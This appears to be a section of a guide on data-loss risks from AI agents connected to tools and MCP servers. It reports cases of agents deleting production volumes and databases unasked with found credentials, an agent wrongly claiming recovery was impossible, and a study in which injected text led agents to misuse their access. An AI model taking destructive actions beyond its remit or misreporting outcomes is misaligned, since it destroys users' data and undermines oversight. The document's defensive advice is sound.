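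The best-documented case from 2026 is that of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* dates the loss of the company's production data to 24 April, and the founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where the company tests changes. It encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds and used an access token that the agent had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the deletion of production data.

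The agent deleted a storage volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. When asked to explain, the model quoted a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user requested them, and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The model generated this explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of the cause. The rule was also too narrow for its purpose, because deleting a storage volume is not a git command.

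PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup and reconstructed newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. By 27 April, Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. A token that covered only domain settings would have prevented the deletion, and a delay before the deletion took effect would have let Crane cancel it.

*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes another loss, in which the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the agent treated live systems as duplicates that it could safely remove. It destroyed the site's network, services and a database with years of course data. Grigorev restored the data with help from Amazon's cloud support. He wrote that he had removed safety checks by letting the agent both prepare and execute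 the changes. A person reviewing the planned deletions might have noticed the live database among them.

None of these accounts describes a loss through an MCP server. Replit's agent used the platform's own database access, Gemini CLI ran file commands, and the Cursor agent called Railway's API directly, although Railway also offers an MCP server. The report on Grigorev does not mention MCP. The cases can't show how often MCP servers lose data, nor are they a representative sample of agent errors, since small losses rarely make the news. But an MCP server with the same access and an equivalent tool could have carried out the same operations.

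### Why a local sandbox does little for a remote service

Suppose an MCP server manages a company's repositories on GitHub. It runs in a container without any of the user's files and can connect only to GitHub. When the agent calls the server's tool for deleting a branch, the server sends an encrypted request to GitHub. The kernel checks only the connection, which the policy permits. The request carries a valid token, so GitHub deletes the branch. The branch was never on the user's machine, so file rules there could not protect it, and blocking the connection would have stopped the server from doing any work.

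The credential given to a GitHub MCP server determines how much damage is possible. The NSA describes a case where the user grants blanket access, which lets the server's tools read and write in all the user's repositories, public and private. The agency reports that malicious or compromised tools could read sensitive content from private repositories and publish it in public ones without the user's knowledge. The granted access permits both steps. A token limited to a single public repository would not have let the tools read any private content.

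A proxy that keeps the token outside the sandbox does not prevent misuse, because it adds the token to harmful and harmless requests alike. To tell them apart, the proxy would have to inspect each request's operation and target as well as its address.

A sandbox can still help by hiding credentials the agent was never meant to use. In the PocketOS case, the deletion would have failed if the sandbox had stopped the agent from either reading the file with the token or connecting to Railway. A token left in the project folder creates the same risk, because the agent can read it through a file server and then use it through any tool that sends arbitrary web requests. The user has in effect connected the agent to a service, even though the configuration file lists no server for it.

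### Servers that are safe separately but not together

MCP servers do not connect to each other directly, but the results from all of them enter the same conversation, and the model can copy text from there into the arguments of any tool. Suppose one server reads private notes and writes to the project folder, while another reads public tickets and writes to a public issue tracker. Each has one possible flow of data when used alone:

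- private notes → project folder
- public tickets → issue tracker

With both servers in one session, the agent can also copy private notes to the issue tracker and public tickets into the project folder. The private notes may then become public, and injected text from a ticket may end up in a file that another agent later reads. In general, *n* servers that each read from one place and write to one place allow *n* flows if each runs in its own session and *n*² if they all share one. Ten such servers in one session allow 100 flows. Splitting them into two sessions of five reduces the total to 50, with 25 in each.

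This kind of disclosure can happen without an attacker. An agent might include a log file in a bug report because it helps to explain the bug, without noticing that the log contains a password. The file server correctly returns a file from its directory and the issue server correctly posts a ticket, but a check in either server covers only that server's operation.

Servers can also destroy data together. If an agent empties a file by mistake and then calls a synchronisation server, that server may replace the good remote copy with the empty one. Or one server might return an outdated list of unused storage volumes, and the agent might use another server to delete a volume on that list. The deletion server can verify that the volume exists and that the token covers it, but not that the list was current.

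The NSA suggests separating tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle, for example keeping tools for public data such as weather reports apart from tools for health or financial records. This is more dependable than asking the model to keep them apart, provided the user doesn't connect both groups to the same session. The agency also describes clients that cannot specify a unique identifier for each tool. If two servers offer tools with similar names, a call meant for one may reach the other, so even a user who knows what each server can do may misjudge which one will act.

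An agent that is refused permission to overwrite `notes.txt` can have a Git server restore an older version over it, just as it can get around a missing delete tool through another server. Two interfaces to one service can also enforce different rules. Railway's dashboard waited 48 hours before deleting a storage volume, while its programming interface deleted the volume at once. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent bypassed existing protections by going directly to the older interface. A rule protects data reliably only if the system that holds the data enforces it on every route to the data.

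### How often injected text led agents to misuse their access

The incidents show what can happen but not how often. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of that gap by measuring how often an agent with legitimate access uses that access on an attacker's behalf. Its test system, GrantBox, runs real MCP servers in a container that can be reset after each attack. The researchers connected ten servers with a total of 122 tools, including tools for cloud systems, email, notes, travel, a local file system and Git.

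A language model generated 100 legitimate requests and 50 malicious ones from random combinations of these servers. The legitimate requests involved an average of 3.15 servers and 5.67 tools. The malicious requests used at most two servers, because Zhang and colleagues assumed that attackers prefer short routes. The model then gave each malicious request a plausible reason, so that it would look like a natural part of the work. Of the 50 malicious requests, 36% were meant to disclose data and 24% to disrupt cloud systems. The rest were meant to tamper with the user's workspace, destroy data or exhaust resources.

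The researchers paired each legitimate request with five randomly chosen malicious ones, planted in material the agent encountered during the task. This gave 500 attacks for each model in each of two modes. In ReAct mode, the agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the previous one. In Plan-and-Execute mode, it first writes a complete plan to use as a guide. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

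| Model | ReAct | Plan-and-Execute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

Planning before acting helped three of the four models, probably because a tool call that serves an injected instruction doesn't fit the plan. It made DeepSeek-V3 slightly worse, and even in the best result, about seven in ten attacks still succeeded. Planning also makes an agent less flexible when something unexpected happens.

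Zhang and colleagues write that the models were more likely to notice attacks involving critical privileges, such as destroying data, and often asked for confirmation. Their results only partly support this, so users can't rely on a model to be more careful when an attack could do more harm. Averaged over the four models, attacks that destroyed data succeeded about 92% of the time in ReAct mode, more often than attacks that disclosed data. In Plan-and-Execute mode, both kinds succeeded about 80% of the time. Attacks that disrupted cloud systems succeeded less often than average in both modes, but still in most cases.

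The study tested models without any added defences, so it doesn't measure how well a filter, a narrower token or an approval prompt would have worked. It covers prompt injection but not an agent's own mistakes, and newer models have since replaced all four. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers judged whether an attack had succeeded. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the risk from a current product. They do show that the tools a model could access had almost no protection against misuse when the model's judgement was the only remaining barrier.

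### Narrow credentials and separate production access

If neither the model nor the server can reliably recognise a harmful call, the user can still limit what the call can reach. For a remote service, the first step is to limit the token's access. According to Abdelwahab, Railway issues tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and users can restrict project tokens further to one environment. PocketOS had a token for the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required.

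Crane wrote that Railway's tokens had no scopes, which conflicts with Abdelwahab's list. But the tokens on that list limit where the holder can act, but not what they can do there. A token for the production project would still have been too broad for managing web domains if it could also delete the project's storage. Crane asks for tokens that a user can limit by operation, environment and resource. Such a token could permit only changes to domain settings in one environment.

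A short token lifetime addresses a different weakness. The PocketOS token was still valid long after anyone had thought about it. If it had expired an hour after its creation, the agent couldn't have used it. Expiry can't stop an agent from misusing a valid token during a task, and this deletion took only nine seconds. The NSA notes that MCP's core specification, as of May 2026, recommended expiry and rotation in some drafts but required neither.

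Railway's remote MCP server issues short-lived tokens, keeps none on disk and lets the user choose which projects the client may access. These are improvements over a long-lived token in a file. The server also has a fixed set of tools, but if one of them can delete or replace something, an agent can still apply it to the wrong target. An agent that finds another token on the disk can bypass the server altogether. The fixed set of tools therefore doesn't support Abdelwahab's claim that "it’s not possible for an agent to go rogue".

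Production access should require its own credential, even when the same person works on both staging and production. An agent that confuses the two then gets an error, because its staging token doesn't work in production. With MCP, a developer could configure one server entry for the development database and another, with a read-only account, for production, and connect the second only when a task needs it. SaaStr recommends giving an agent production access only with explicit, temporary authorisation.

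Replit now applies this separation by default. According to its documentation, the agent can edit the development database but can only read production data, through a copy that accepts no changes. The agent can still affect live data in one way. When the user publishes a new version of the application, Replit also applies the agent's changes to the structure of the development database, such as a removed column, to production. The platform first flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy, and waits for approval. The last safeguard is therefore the user's review, which happens once at publication rather than at every step of the agent's work.

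### Versions, delayed deletion and backups

Separation doesn't help when the agent has to change the data that matters, for example when it edits a manuscript or reorganises a folder. In these cases, the practical aim is to make its changes reversible. Versioned storage keeps a file's earlier versions when a program overwrites or deletes it. If an agent empties every file in `/work/app`, the storage adds an empty version of each, and the user can restore the previous ones. Gupta could have recovered the files this way.

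Git protects source code in a similar way, but only what someone has committed. By default it stores its history in a subfolder of the project, so a file server with write access to the project can usually damage the history along with the files. Keeping a copy on another machine protects the history if the agent's credential can't rewrite that copy. According to SaaStr, Replit's checkpoints have recorded the workspace, the conversation with the agent and the state of the database together since the changes that followed Lemkin's loss.

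With delayed deletion, a delete command makes data unavailable at once but removes it permanently only after a set period. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS loss, the same command deleted another Railway customer's database volume. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. Railway extended the window to the API after the PocketOS loss.

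A delay protects data only if someone notices the loss in time. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but a deletion on a Friday afternoon might go unnoticed until Monday, after a 48-hour window has closed. Replit keeps a removed production database for seven days, but its documentation says that restoring deleted rows or tables requires a separate recovery feature. Likewise, a delay on deleting files does not protect a file that the agent overwrites. The agent must also lack permission to shorten the delay or empty the holding area, or it could complete the deletion as part of the same clean-up.

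The developer of a local file server can delay permanent deletion without help from the operating system. A delete tool could move the file to a holding folder outside the allowed directories and record its original location. None of the server's tools would accept a path in that folder, and a separate program could delete each file after a month there. This works best when the agent has no command tool, since it might use one to reach the folder.

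Backups are the remaining protection when the original and its versions are gone. Crane wrote that Railway stored volume backups in the same volume as the data, so one command removed both, and quoted the line "wiping a volume deletes all backups" from Railway's documentation. In Abdelwahab's account, however, the command made the backups look unavailable, and Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. Railway recovered the data, but for more than 30 hours Crane did not know whether that was possible and ran the business on a three-month-old copy.

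A backup should therefore be somewhere the agent's credentials can't reach, such as a separate account. It is safer for the backup system to fetch the data with a read-only credential than for the working machine to send it, because the working machine then doesn't need permission to change the backups. The system also has to keep several generations, because if it keeps only the latest copy, the next scheduled run after a bad overwrite replaces the good data. More frequent backups reduce the amount of work that can be lost. With daily backups, PocketOS would have had to reconstruct at most about a day of bookings instead of three months.

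Someone has to test the restore procedure before it is needed, without relying on the agent. Replit's agent wrongly said that recovery was impossible, and Lemkin told Fortune that the right response would have been to challenge that claim. An agent that treats the data as lost may also overwrite what remains while trying to rebuild it. After a suspected loss, the user should stop the agent, then ask the provider or check the backups directly.

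### What logs add

A log of each tool call, with its path and time, can show which files to restore, though it can't restore them. If an agent has changed 40 files in an hour, the user can use the log to recover those files without undoing everyone else's work. A log is also more trustworthy than the agent's own account, which was wrong about recovery in the Replit case and about the success of its commands in the Gemini case. The NSA recommends recording the identities involved in each call and, where feasible, a cryptographic hash of its result, which can be used later to verify what the tool returned. MCP leaves the details of logging to implementers, and the agency finds that many record very little or nothing.

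Where the log is kept affects what it can show. A log in the host records the calls that the client sent, but not what a server did on its own. GrantBox addresses this by recording the web requests that each server sends to outside services. Neither log would have been enough for PocketOS, where the agent reached Railway without using an MCP server. Only the service that holds the data receives every request, so its log is the one to consult after a remote deletion. That log can identify the agent only if the agent has its own token, because requests from a person or deployment script that shares the token may look the same.

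Logs can also trigger an alert while damage is in progress. An alert after the third unexpected deletion could save the rest of a folder, though it would come too late for a single call that deletes a whole volume. The agent shouldn't be able to edit or delete the log. Access to the log also needs limits, because the recorded parameters can include passwords and private text.
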